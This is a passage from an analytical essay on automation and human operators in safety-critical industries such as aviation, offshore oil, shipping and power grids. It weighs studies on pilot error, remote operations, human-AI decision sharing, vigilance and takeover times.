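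Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites laboratory work showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Automatic alarms can replace continuous watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. There is also a logical difficulty in asking operators to check a computer's decisions when the company installed it because it decides better than they do.

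Automation can even hide a fault while it develops. Suppose the outlet valve in the gas plant had been sticking a little more each day for a week. The control loop would have compensated by commanding the valve slightly wider each day, and the pressure graph would have stayed flat at 60 bar. The operator would have learned of the fault only when the loop could no longer compensate, whereas someone adjusting the valve by hand might have noticed it on the second day.

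Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap, and thought that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response. Her argument applies to the remaining cases, such as an aircraft in flight, which a person or a machine must keep stable. For those cases, she suggested that operators take manual control for part of every shift or practise on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. At one plant she knew of, operators got practice by switching the process to manual at night when no manager was there to stop them.

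The argument is stronger about the operator's job than about overall safety. Suppose a plant has 100 emergencies that need an operator, who handles 95 of them. Automation cuts the emergencies to five, and the operator, now out of practice, handles three. Failures have fallen from five to two, even though the operator has lost skill, as Bainbridge argues. If automation had cut the emergencies only to 20, with the same 60% success rate, failures would have risen from five to eight. Whether automation helps depends on both how many emergencies it prevents and how much skill operators lose. Experiments on monitoring and skill can measure only the loss of skill.

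She also expected people to remain substantially involved, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Driverless metros and robotaxis suggest that the public is more willing to accept such systems than she thought.

### What AI adds

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, is best known for her work on how well people follow what is happening around them. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, holds that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and that AI creates new difficulties because it takes on cognitive tasks. She lists five ironies, which Havtil's *Five AI paradoxes* brought to the attention of the Norwegian offshore industry. In plain terms, they are:

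- AI is still not intelligent enough for many of the jobs that people intend for it.
- People find it hard to understand what an AI system is doing.
- They find it hard to adapt their own behaviour to its shortcomings.
- Its limits and biases are hard to see, and can bias the decisions of people who use it.
- People find it hard to judge how reliable it is.

The compressor model that catches 95 of 100 failing bearings illustrates several of these. If operators knew which five it would miss, they could inspect those machines themselves. Usually nobody knows, so they have to either trust the model for every machine or inspect them all. Bias can arise when software ranks the possible causes of an alarm. An operator who sees "faulty transmitter" at the top of the list may look for evidence of that and give less thought to a stuck valve.

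The first irony is the most dated, because AI has become far more capable since 2023, but the other four do not depend on AI being weak. Bainbridge's point about practice also applies to judgment, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and so gives operators fewer chances to learn what those mistakes look like.

### Variability as an asset

In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker apply Bainbridge's method to their own field, the study of how people work with equipment. They think the field has compared people with machines from the start, on terms that favour machines. People do the same job differently from one day to the next, and the field has tried to remove this variability through training, procedures, design and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker call the variability "an indispensable asset", because real conditions never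 quite match the ones that designers and procedure writers imagined.

One of their examples is Cook and Woods's study of anaesthetic teams in the 1990s. The teams had new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery, and had to set it up specially before each operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Technicians plugged in cables, labelled channels, zeroed sensors and rearranged the display. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. Anyone who judged the equipment by how smoothly the operations went would have given its design credit for the staff's work.

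Hollnagel and Dekker also question the assumption that a machine can replace a person and leave everything else unchanged. That assumption holds only when the parts of a system do not interact. If software takes over the gas-plant operator's routine adjustments, for instance, the operator may also stop telephoning the plant upstream because there is no longer a reason to call.

Hollnagel and Dekker go too far in claiming that no system could function without human variability. A relief valve works without it, and a protective relay would be dangerous if it departed from its set response. Human variability also includes mistakes, such as those of the British train drivers who misread junction signals and accelerated. Hollnagel and Dekker concede part of this, since they want to keep variability within acceptable limits and object mainly to doing so by enforcing compliance. They advise asking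 workers why they do a job the way they do and what obstacles management puts in their way. That should help a company find useful adaptations that workers have already made, but it helps less in predicting which new ones will be safe.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel named two ways of thinking about safety. In Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Investigators look for the causes of accidents and remove them, and they tend to treat people as a source of error. In Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right. Researchers study ordinary work and treat the adjustments people make as part of the reason it goes well.

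After a year without a pressure accident at the gas plant, a Safety-I investigator would have little to study. A Safety-II researcher would ask the operators how they kept the vessel within its limits on days when the flow from upstream changed without warning, and they might mention the telephone call.

The best case for Safety-II is that accidents in very safe industries are too rare to learn from quickly. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) make this case in detail in the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. They note that at one fatal accident per ten million flights, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to show in the statistics, and by then thousands of other things have changed.

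However, researchers who study successes can draw the wrong lesson. In a very safe system, a pilot who takes a risk will nearly always land safely, so a study of safe landings will include plenty of bad habits. Holbrook and colleagues recognise the problem. They point out that abandoning a take-off is sometimes safer than continuing and sometimes not, so nobody can classify it as good or bad without knowing the circumstances. They regard the two approaches as complementary, which seems right. Safety-I also has a good record. For example, collision-avoidance units became compulsory on American airliners after investigators had studied mid-air collisions.

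### What error statistics count

People who want to automate aviation often cite the share of accidents that involve human error. Holbrook and colleagues put that share at up to 80%, and describe how Uber cited pilot error in arguing that air taxis should become fully autonomous as quickly as possible.

The share of accidents attributed to pilot error varies with the method of counting. Slides from 2013 by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, list pilot error as a primary factor in 66% to 75% of all accidents. *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) examined official reports on 558 mishaps at US airlines between 1983 and 2002. According to a summary of the results in Scientific American's *Cleared for Takeoff*, 378 of these mishaps had other causes, so pilot error played a part in about 32%. The sample included mishaps to aircraft that were standing still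 or leaving the gate, when pilots have less opportunity to cause one.

The share of accidents attributed to human error can also be high because machines have improved. Suppose an industry has 50 accidents a year from mechanical failure and 50 from human error. If better engines cut the mechanical accidents to ten, human error accounts for 50 of the remaining 60, or 83%, although people are making no more mistakes than before. *Accident Rates*, a page on Code7700, a website for pilots, makes this point about aviation. Accidents involving human error can even become less common, as in Baker's data, where mishaps involving pilot error fell 40%, from 14.2 to 8.5 per ten million flights.

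Deciding what counts as an error is also difficult. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reviews studies of how pilots respond to malfunctions. In some of these studies, researchers work out a correct response to each malfunction and grade the pilot against it. Chandra and colleagues object that this method suits individuals but not crews, whose members are supposed to make up for each other's gaps, and that it ignores stress.

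The errors are real, but where people make most of the decisions, most failures will involve a human decision. The share of accidents involving human error cannot show how many accidents people prevent.

### The 157,000 interventions

In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, the NASA psychologist Holbrook (2019) used what he called a thought experiment to try to quantify pilots' contribution to safety. Jets worldwide made 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. He assumed that human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, and that pilots intervened to manage a malfunction on 20% of the flights without accidents.

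| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention or error | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Neither | 195,199,690 | 78 |

Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000. That ratio is not in Holbrook's slides, but *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the American pilots' union ALPA, states that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which a human error contributed. The British pilots' union, BALPA, presents the figure as an estimate from a NASA study and refers to pilot error rather than human error in general.

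The 20% comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), in which regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots examined how crews use automated flight systems. In its data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights around the world, a malfunction was "a threat" on 20% of flights. The working group wrote that crews must deal with malfunctions, so Holbrook's wording is a fair reading. It did not report that pilots had intervened on 20% of flights or saved them, so the unions' phrase "to keep flights safe" goes further than the evidence.

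Not every intervention prevents an accident, because crews deal with many malfunctions that would never have brought an aircraft down. The 20% figure does not separate serious malfunctions from slight ones. The working group found that malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the 26 accidents it reviewed. It chose those accidents for their relevance to automated flight systems, so the share may not hold for accidents in general. If it did, 58 of the 388 accidents would have involved a malfunction. As a rough estimate, that is one accident for every 840,000 flights with a malfunction, compared with one for every 590,000 flights without. Malfunctions are unlikely to make flying safer, so probably most of them were minor or crews handled the serious ones very well. These figures cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

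The ratio is more useful as a break-even point. The important figure is the proportion of malfunctions that would have ended in an accident without human intervention, and nobody has measured it.

| Malfunctions that would have ended in an accident | Accidents averted, 2007–2016 | Averted per error-related accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
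| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 0.2 |

On these assumptions, people prevent more accidents than they contribute to if more than one in 157,000 malfunctions would have been disastrous without human intervention. That seems likely, since someone has to land the aircraft. But this compares an aircraft managed by people with one that nobody is managing, whereas the real alternative is an aircraft with better automation.

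A machine might have managed many of these malfunctions. According to the working group, pilots usually handle them with written procedures and checklists, which are relatively easy to automate. The group also found rare cases in which pilots had to rely on knowledge and experience because no checklist existed or several failures required several checklists at once. The argument for keeping people rests mainly on these rare cases, which are not counted separately in the 20%.

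Another weakness is that the ratio rises whenever accidents fall, for any reason. If a new automatic device halved the number of accidents and nothing else changed, the ratio would double to about 314,000, and pilots would appear twice as valuable.

However, the figure leaves out much of what pilots do. The working group reports that only one flight in ten exactly follows the plan the crew first entered in the flight computer, and that bad weather is a threat on almost 60% of flights. Pilots also catch equipment errors. For example, some holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and the system relies on pilots to check them.

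The ratio therefore does not measure how many accidents pilots prevent, but it does show how little of aviation the error statistics cover. They describe 388 flights out of 244 million, chosen because they ended badly. Even if human error contributed to 80% of those accidents, the statistics cannot establish whether replacing pilots would lead to more accidents or fewer.

### Arrivals that depart from the plan

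Researchers can use routine flight data to study the other flights. Many large airports publish standard arrival routes, which set the path, heights and speeds for aircraft coming in to land. Holbrook and colleagues report an analysis of more than ten million flights into 32 US airports. Only 12.4% stayed within 300 feet of the published heights and within a mile of the route's centreline all the way down.

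A flight counts as non-compliant if it misses a single restriction, so occasional lapses can make most flights non-compliant. For example, a hypothetical aircraft that must meet ten restrictions, with an independent 81% chance of meeting each, will meet all ten only about 12% of the time. The data therefore do not show that pilots ignore the rules, or improve on them, seven times out of eight.

The tracks also do not record why an aircraft left the profile. The crew may have been avoiding a storm, or a controller may have given them a shortcut or kept them high to make room for other traffic. Some published profiles may be hard to fly, and some crews may have flown them badly. Holbrook and colleagues leave the interpretation open. The finding is good evidence that published procedures describe ordinary arrivals poorly, which matters to anyone designing a machine to fly them, but it is not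 evidence that leaving the profile made anyone safer.

### What pilots and controllers do before trouble starts

To find out why people depart from plans, the NASA researchers interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at an American airport and asked each to describe an unexpected event during routine work. They also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers, who had an average of 33 years' experience.

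Many of the accounts were about acting early. Pilots compared the time they had with the time a task would need, and "bought time" if they were short of it. They prepared an alternative plan and decided in advance what would make them switch to it. They listened to other crews on the shared radio frequency, and to voices for signs of stress or inexperience. After hitting a bird, a crew might report it on that frequency to warn the aircraft behind, even though this didn't help their own. Sometimes pilots chose to wait, because acting without a crucial piece of information could have made matters worse.

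Nine of the 12 controllers said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure specified, and seven of them did so daily. Hardly any of these decisions reach the safety databases. Controllers told the researchers that adapting was part of their job, and that they would be reluctant to report it unless they had done something extraordinary. The reporting forms do not encourage such reports either. NASA's own incident-reporting system had 47 categories for what went wrong and what contributed to it, but only four for how the controller responded.

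These interviews are with small samples of people describing their own good work. The controllers had also attended a presentation on resilience before being asked whether they showed it. The interviews are useful for learning what kinds of things people do, but they are little help in judging how often people do them or how much difference it makes.

The researchers therefore looked for traces of the same habits in flight recordings. They trained a machine-learning program on flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet before landing and flights that were not, so that it could recognise the warning signs. Then they searched the normal flights for moments when the signs appeared and then disappeared. In one example the selected speed came down in time, and in another the pilot slowed the descent.

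The researchers also examined 980 departures from Barcelona, where crews can choose when to test the rudder and other control surfaces before take-off. Nearly half did it at the same right-angled turn onto the taxiway beside the runway, and none did it before the aircraft started to taxi. The researchers think pilots may fit the check around their other tasks, though the pattern could equally be habit. Recordings like these can confirm that pilots adjust their work, but not that an accident would have followed if they hadn't. Simulators allow a more direct test, because researchers can give the same malfunction to a full crew and to a single pilot, as NASA has done.

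## The view that the human role moves and the organisation decides the outcome

A simulator trial that varies crew size holds other factors fixed, such as training, procedures and the crew's authority to divert. People who hold the third view think these factors matter most. They think that setting people against machines misdescribes systems in which each depends on the other. In their view, automation moves human work elsewhere, and risk rises or falls with staffing, contracts, training, authority and regulation. The view is sensible, but it fits so many outcomes that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

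### FonCSI's analysis

The fullest statement of the view comes from FonCSI, a foundation in Toulouse that funds research on industrial safety. A group of academics and industry experts met fifteen times to consider how hazardous industries would manage safety between 2030 and 2040. *Industrial safety in a changing world* (Kamaté, 2023) condenses their conclusions into seven challenges and three recommendations.

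The central argument comes from *Bringing together humanity and technology in context* (Bieder, 2024). People who start from human abilities stress empathy, judgment and making sense of a situation, while those who start from technology stress computing power and speed. Bieder thinks neither starting point fits real operations, where people and digital tools affect each other in more ways than through a screen, and politics, culture and the organisation affect both.

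The model that detects failing compressor bearings illustrates her point. It learned from recordings that maintenance workers had labelled "healthy" or "failed". Suppose the company hands maintenance to a contractor, and the contract doesn't pay for writing down what the workers find. The next version of the model will learn from worse labels and miss more failing bearings, although the software and the control-room operators are the same. Comparing the operator with the model would not reveal that the gap in the contract was the cause.

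Bieder and Villena-López, in their chapter for Laroche and colleagues, expect more cases like this as companies subcontract more work to firms with different objectives. They also worry about regulators, because operating companies collect the data and employ the people who can analyse it. An inspector may have to negotiate for access to both. Some authorities already lack the staff to write technical rules and ask large companies to help. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, investigators criticised the American aviation regulator for lacking independence from the industry.

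FonCSI's own publications do not always keep to the third view. *20 ans d'évolution de la culture de sécurité, et demain ?* (2024), a magazine from FonCSI's sister institute, Icsi, summarises the seven challenges and argues that people must keep control of decisions because AI that learns by itself can create new uncertainties. It also says that human qualities will always be necessary for safety. This claim is closer to the second view, and Bieder's argument does not support the word "always". If the outcome depends on context, a machine should do better alone in some contexts, such as clearing a short circuit.

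The foundation's sponsors include Airbus, the electricity company EDF, the railway SNCF and TotalEnergies, according to FonCSI. They also include a rail safety authority and a nuclear safety institute. The companies have an interest in the idea that good management can make automation safe. That does not make the idea wrong, but it is a reason to check it against cases.

### An oil field run from shore

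Aker BP is developing Yggdrasil, an oil and gas field off Norway. Havtil (2026), the safety regulator's audit report on the project, describes three platforms. Munin, a production platform, has no crew, and Hugin B, which holds wellheads, will normally be empty too. Hugin A has a drilling rig and living quarters, and will have a crew for the first few years, but Aker BP hopes eventually to leave it empty for four weeks in every six. People on Hugin A can monitor the field, but operators on shore will normally do all the monitoring and control. Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations* says the control room is in Stavanger and production run from there will start in 2027.

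Other jobs are moving to the same city. SINTEF's *Hvordan få HF tidlig inn i et utviklingsprosjekt*, a presentation on involving human-factors specialists early in development projects, says drivers will operate the platforms' cranes from an office building. It lists "gamification" among the risks, presumably because a driver who sees the load only on a screen may handle it as if playing a game. Aker Solutions' *Successful robotics pilot boosts remote capabilities in Yggdrasil development* describes operators in Stavanger driving a robot around another platform, where it took photographs, read temperatures and measured gas. Aker BP's *Ran subsea operation from shore* adds that a specialist on shore can work for several projects at once.

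The clearest safety gain comes from keeping people away from danger, and it depends little on who makes better decisions. A fire on an empty platform cannot kill anyone on board, and a worker who stays in Stavanger does not have to fly out by helicopter.

However, some of the work people did on site may not transfer to remote staff. Photographs, temperatures and gas readings from an unstaffed platform will not replace the gas-plant operator who heard the odd-sounding pipework, unless the platform also has a microphone and somebody on shore has time to listen. Repairs that must be done by hand have to wait for a crew to travel out, which depends on the weather.

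The operators also depend on a connection that a crew on the platform would not need. If it fails, they can neither monitor nor control the process. The audit described in Havtil's *Aker BP Yggdrasil industrial ICT safety instrumented functions* aimed to check, among other things, how the company had designed the communications to stay stable and secure, and whether the emergency shutdown system could bring the platforms to a safe state despite disruptions or outages. Fixed logic on the platform therefore has to perform the last-resort function that a local crew might once have shared.

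Supplier contracts also matter. An interview in Offshore's *Yggdrasil project sets standard for remote, digital field management* names two subscription software suppliers, Aize and Cognite, and a Microsoft cloud product that carries data between them. An emergency shutdown should not need any of these, but the people planning maintenance from Stavanger probably will. If one of the services stops on a Sunday, how quickly the supplier restores it depends on the contract.

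### One person, several ships

Shore control of ships follows the same pattern, with the added temptation to give one person several vessels. In the 2010s, the European research project MUNIN proposed that one operator on shore could watch six unmanned cargo ships. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board, which its owner planned to remove in stages.

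An officer on the bridge feels the hull slam into waves and hears the engine's pitch change, but an operator on shore has to get the same information from numbers and camera images, for several ships in turn. How well that works depends heavily on how many ships need help at once.

Suppose one operator supervises six ships, and each needs the operator's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will need it at once about 3% of the time, or 47 minutes a day, which a colleague at the next desk could cover. If all six are in the same storm and each needs attention 30% of the time, that overlap rises to 58% of the time, even though the technology is the same. A company that staffs the control room for the average day is therefore making a safety decision, even if nobody there thinks of it as one.

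### Grid operators with more to balance

Automation does not always leave people with less to do. On a power grid, supply has to match demand from second to second. If a wind front arrives an hour early, output rises before anyone needs the power, and the grid's frequency climbs above its target of 50 hertz. Automatic reserves correct small deviations within seconds. Operators and slower reserves correct the rest, and more wind and solar power means more of these corrections.

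In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) asked Nordic grid operators how their work was changing. Their answers indicated that a more volatile system requires more active balancing, and that operators regard automation as essential for it. The operators also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from having worked with too many tools and with outdated systems.

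Only 15 operators answered the questionnaire. If 12 of them had agreed with a statement, the true share among all such operators could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%, even assuming a random sample. The questionnaire was exploratory and recorded attitudes, so it cannot establish whether anyone balanced the grid better or worse. It does offer some evidence against the assumption that automation must leave operators idle. These operators seem to want automation because they have too much to do, and their doubts are largely about how companies have introduced tools in the past.

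### Dividing one decision between an operator and an AI assistant

AI4REALNET, a European research project, has tried to work out in detail how people and AI could share such work. Its researchers drew up scenarios with power grid companies, two national railways and Portugal's air traffic service. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes several arrangements, which differ mainly in what they leave to the person.

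| Arrangement | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends | An assistant suggests ways to relieve an overloaded power line | Checks the suggestions and chooses |
| Joint exploration | A train dispatcher and an AI system each propose new timetables after a delay | Proposes plans, and tests the AI's plans against facts it lacks |
| Management by consent | AI plans how to split airspace into sectors, and acts if the supervisor agrees | Approves or refuses |
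| Full automation | AI reschedules trains by itself | Reviews results and adjusts priorities and delay limits |

The power-line case shows what the sharing involves. Every line has a thermal limit, because current heats the metal and a hot line sags. If a line stays above its limit for too long, automatic protection disconnects it, which shifts its load onto other lines. Each possible remedy takes time to work, so operators must choose it before the disconnection deadline by at least that much time. Mussi and colleagues call this point the "last time to decide".

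In an invented example, a storm knocks out one of two parallel lines at 14:00. The other line is now overloaded, and protection will disconnect it at 14:20. The assistant offers three remedies:

| Remedy | Lead time | Last time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge a battery beyond the overloaded line | 2 minutes | 14:18 |
| Change the connections at a substation so that power takes another route | 5 minutes | 14:15 |
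| Lower one power station's output and raise another's | 15 minutes | 14:05 |

The assistant ranks the substation option first because it costs least. The operator rejects it because she knows that a repair crew is working there today, which nobody has entered in the system. She then tests the power-station remedy in a simulator. The test finishes at 14:07, too late for that remedy to work by itself. She therefore discharges the battery to relieve the line at once, and has the power stations adjust before the battery runs down.

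The software searched thousands of combinations in seconds, which the operator could not do, but it lacked her information about the crew. The arrangement worked because someone had phoned her about the repair, she had seven minutes free, and the company let her choose a more expensive remedy without asking a manager. If she had also been handling two other alarms, she might have accepted the first suggestion.

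Mussi and colleagues want the assistant to learn from such decisions, but that would help only if it also received the reason for them. If it recorded only the rejection, it might learn to stop suggesting the substation even on days when nobody was working there.

They are also concerned about motivation, because current decision-support systems often increase monotonous monitoring and people lose interest in work whose purpose they cannot see. They recommend giving operators tasks that add up to a meaningful role, and designing the AI so that operators can question it and try out their own ideas. This goes beyond the older approach of giving each task to the human or the machine, whichever does it better.

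The paper makes proposals and does not report a trial in which shared control beat the alternatives. It acknowledges that there are still few real examples of people and AI learning from each other, and that nobody has settled how far human oversight is feasible in practice. The law nonetheless requires such oversight.

### When more companies on one grid use AI

A company can divide the work sensibly in its own control room and still cause trouble for others. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, tests for such effects in a simulated grid.

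Their model has two types of company. Generating companies choose how much power to produce and try to keep costs down, while aggregators choose how much power to draw for groups of customers and try to raise revenue. Every company also incurs a heavy penalty that grows with the gap between total production and total use. In each round, the program picks one company at random, and that company can change its output or consumption unless a communication fault has cut it off. The researchers combined the benefits, costs and penalty into a single score for the whole grid, where higher is better.

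A company usually chooses the option with the best payoff, but sometimes a worse one. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*Tu*), where *u* is its payoff and *T* sets how strongly the company favours good payoffs. If *Tu* differs by 3 between two options, the company picks the worse one about 5% of the time.

The researchers then simulated four versions in which some companies had AI. In the first, these companies could consider every possible level of output or consumption, while the others could consider only levels close to their present one. In the other three, AI companies either acted more often, had half as many communication faults, or chose the best option more reliably. For each version, the researchers increased the number of AI companies in steps, from one of each type to about twelve, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds at every step.

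Only the first version caused trouble. With one AI company of each type the grid improved slowly, and with three of each it improved faster and stayed stable. With six or more of each, a growing number of runs fell away to a much poorer state, from which they rarely or never recovered. The approximate scores were:

| Situation | Score for the whole grid |
|---|---|
| One AI company of each type | −15,000 |
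| Three of each type | −16,000 |
| AI companies restricted to small changes | −970,000 |
| The poor state | −4,500,000 |

The cautious companies acted as a buffer. A company that can change its output by only 5 megawatts makes small mistakes, which the next company can correct. A company that can change its output by 100 megawatts sometimes makes a 100-megawatt mistake. The others may need twenty small changes to repair it, and another company may make a large mistake in the meantime. Restricting the AI companies to small changes also kept the grid stable, but the score was much worse than with a few unrestricted ones.

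This is much weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. In the model that the researchers adapted, every company could already consider every option, and the researchers' own copy of that model often fell into the same poor state with no AI companies. They then added a restriction on the companies without AI. The first version also gave the AI companies a wider choice without making them better at choosing, whereas a company would normally buy AI to get both. The simulation doesn't include overloaded lines or spreading blackouts, so the poor state is an economic loss, not a power cut.

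RAND's popular account says that companies without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the model does not represent how companies interpret anything. The same account concludes that the grid needs capable human oversight, and the working paper also recommends it, but the simulations contain no human overseer. The simulations better support the paper's other proposal, which is to limit the actions that AI can take. Either fixed logic or a grid regulator could impose such a limit.

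The account also reports a separate simulation of a cold week in Europe, in which AI that adjusted heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Together, the two studies suggest that AI can benefit the grid, but that testing one company's system alone can miss a risk that depends on how many other companies have a similar one, which no single operating company can check.

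### Who takes the blame

Work and authority can move away from a person who is still held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest person may absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

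One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. More than a hundred alarms sounded. Other instruments suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted.

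A presidential commission called the operators' actions the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, their procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents, one of which had involved a similar valve. Elish argues that the public story became one of operator error alone, although other people had designed the misleading light and knew about the earlier valve incident.

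The case is less one-sided than the term "moral crumple zone" suggests. Someone who favours machines could fairly point out that the operators controlled the emergency cooling, and that the core would probably have survived if they had left it alone. Applying the term to someone requires first establishing how much they could have known and done, and people will disagree about that. Still, the idea describes a problem that counting jobs or tasks would miss. An operator in Stavanger could keep the same title and legal responsibility but lose the information needed to exercise it.

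### Telling a move from a loss

The claim that the human role moves fits almost any outcome. If a company dismisses half its operators and hires three programmers in another country, one can say the role has moved to the programmers. If it hires nobody, one can still say the role has moved to the designers. The third view therefore predicts little unless it includes a way to tell when the human role has eroded rather than moved.

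It makes most sense to follow each safety function separately and ask who performs it now, with what information and how much time. A few changes from the cases above show how the answers differ.

| Change | The function has moved | The function has eroded |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody walks round the platform | Someone on shore gets equivalent warning in time to act | Nobody gets the warning |
| One operator takes on more ships | A colleague can step in when several need help | Ships wait for attention in bad weather |
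| A supplier understands the software better than the shift does | The supplier must answer within the time a fault allows | The shift has to wait until Monday |
| AI selects the remedy | The operator who answers for it can check and refuse it in time | The operator answers for it but cannot realistically refuse |

Erosion in this sense does not necessarily make a system more dangerous. If a platform shuts itself down safely whenever the connection fails, it may matter little that fewer people can run it by hand. One therefore has to measure both the remaining human ability and the risk that depends on it.

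The view can also be tested, because it predicts that two companies that install the same system with different staffing and training will have clearly different safety records. If their records were much the same, the technology would explain most of the outcome. The evidence so far favours the view but does not settle it. Failings by the operating companies contributed to both the Überlingen collision and the Washington metro crash. But investigators look for organisational causes after accidents, and companies that avoided accidents may have had similar weaknesses.

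The ability to run a system by hand is among the easiest of these things to measure, because a company can test it. Suppose a grid control centre has 30 operators, of whom 24 can restore power manually after a blackout. Five years later it has 20 operators, of whom eight can. If the company picks four operators at random for each shift, the chance that none of them can restore power manually rises from about one in 1,800 to about one in ten. A manager could prevent such shifts for the time being by putting at least one of the eight on every shift, but would first need to know which operators they were.

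## Can people who supervise automation still take over?

Most people who supervise automation can still take over, but they tend to do so later, and with a poorer grasp of what is wrong, than someone who was doing the job all along. Psychologists have studied four reasons for this. Supervisors may stop watching closely (falling vigilance), or watch without following what the system is doing (being out of the loop). They may believe the machine when it is wrong (automation bias), or lose the ability to do the job themselves (skill decay). Experiments support all four, but many used students and simulators, so they are better evidence that these effects exist than of how many accidents they cause.

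### Falling vigilance

During the Second World War, British radar operators spent hours watching for faint, infrequent signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) simulated this task with a clock face whose pointer jumped one step a second. Volunteers had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more than that for the rest of the two hours. Bainbridge's remark that nobody can keep an effective watch for much more than half an hour is based on this work.

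Most operators, however, have other tasks besides monitoring automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had 24 people steer and manage fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. Participants whose automation was equally reliable throughout caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose automation kept changing in reliability. When people had only the engines to monitor, they caught nearly all the failures.

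So fatigue is only part of the problem. Someone with three tasks will sensibly give the least attention to the one that seems to be going well. This makes supervising AI difficult, because each improvement in a model gives its supervisor another reason to attend to something else.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time. That fell to 12% when they steered by hand with a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and to 7% with neither aid. Wandering thoughts were not associated with worse steering in this part of the experiment, but they were associated with worse performance on the navigation and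 fault-finding tasks the same pilots were given.

### Out of the loop

A person can watch a screen attentively and still not follow what the system is doing. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Before the program failed, some people made every decision themselves, some shared the work with it, and some left all the decisions to it.

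The people who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to make decisions just after it failed. These effects were smaller among people who had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect with modern AI. In the study, 47 chemical-engineering students ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. About half had an AI assistant that detected the fault and recommended actions, including exact valve settings. These students reacted and recovered faster and found the work less demanding, but they scored lower on questionnaires about how well they understood the situation. The abstract mentions increased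 awareness, but the detailed results contradict this.

The plant suffered about as much harm in both groups, even though the students with AI had a weaker understanding. But Abbas and colleagues had designed the experiment so that the AI's advice was always close to the best available. No student had to take over from an assistant that was wrong, which is when understanding would matter most.

### How quickly drivers take over

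Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars, where a driver may have only a few seconds to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments and found an average of 2.72 seconds between a warning or hazard and the driver's first action. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres in that time. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

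| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard or limit | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a video | 0.29 s slower |
| Warning signs that a takeover is coming | 0.54 s faster |
| Second takeover in the same experiment | 1.00 s faster |
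| Audible warning instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, warning signs and audible warnings are each based on five or fewer experiments. Age made no consistent difference, even between people in their twenties and people around seventy.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In the experiment with the slowest takeovers, they had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it, presumably to look around and settle into position. Takeover times therefore partly reflect how long drivers choose to take, not just how quickly they can act.

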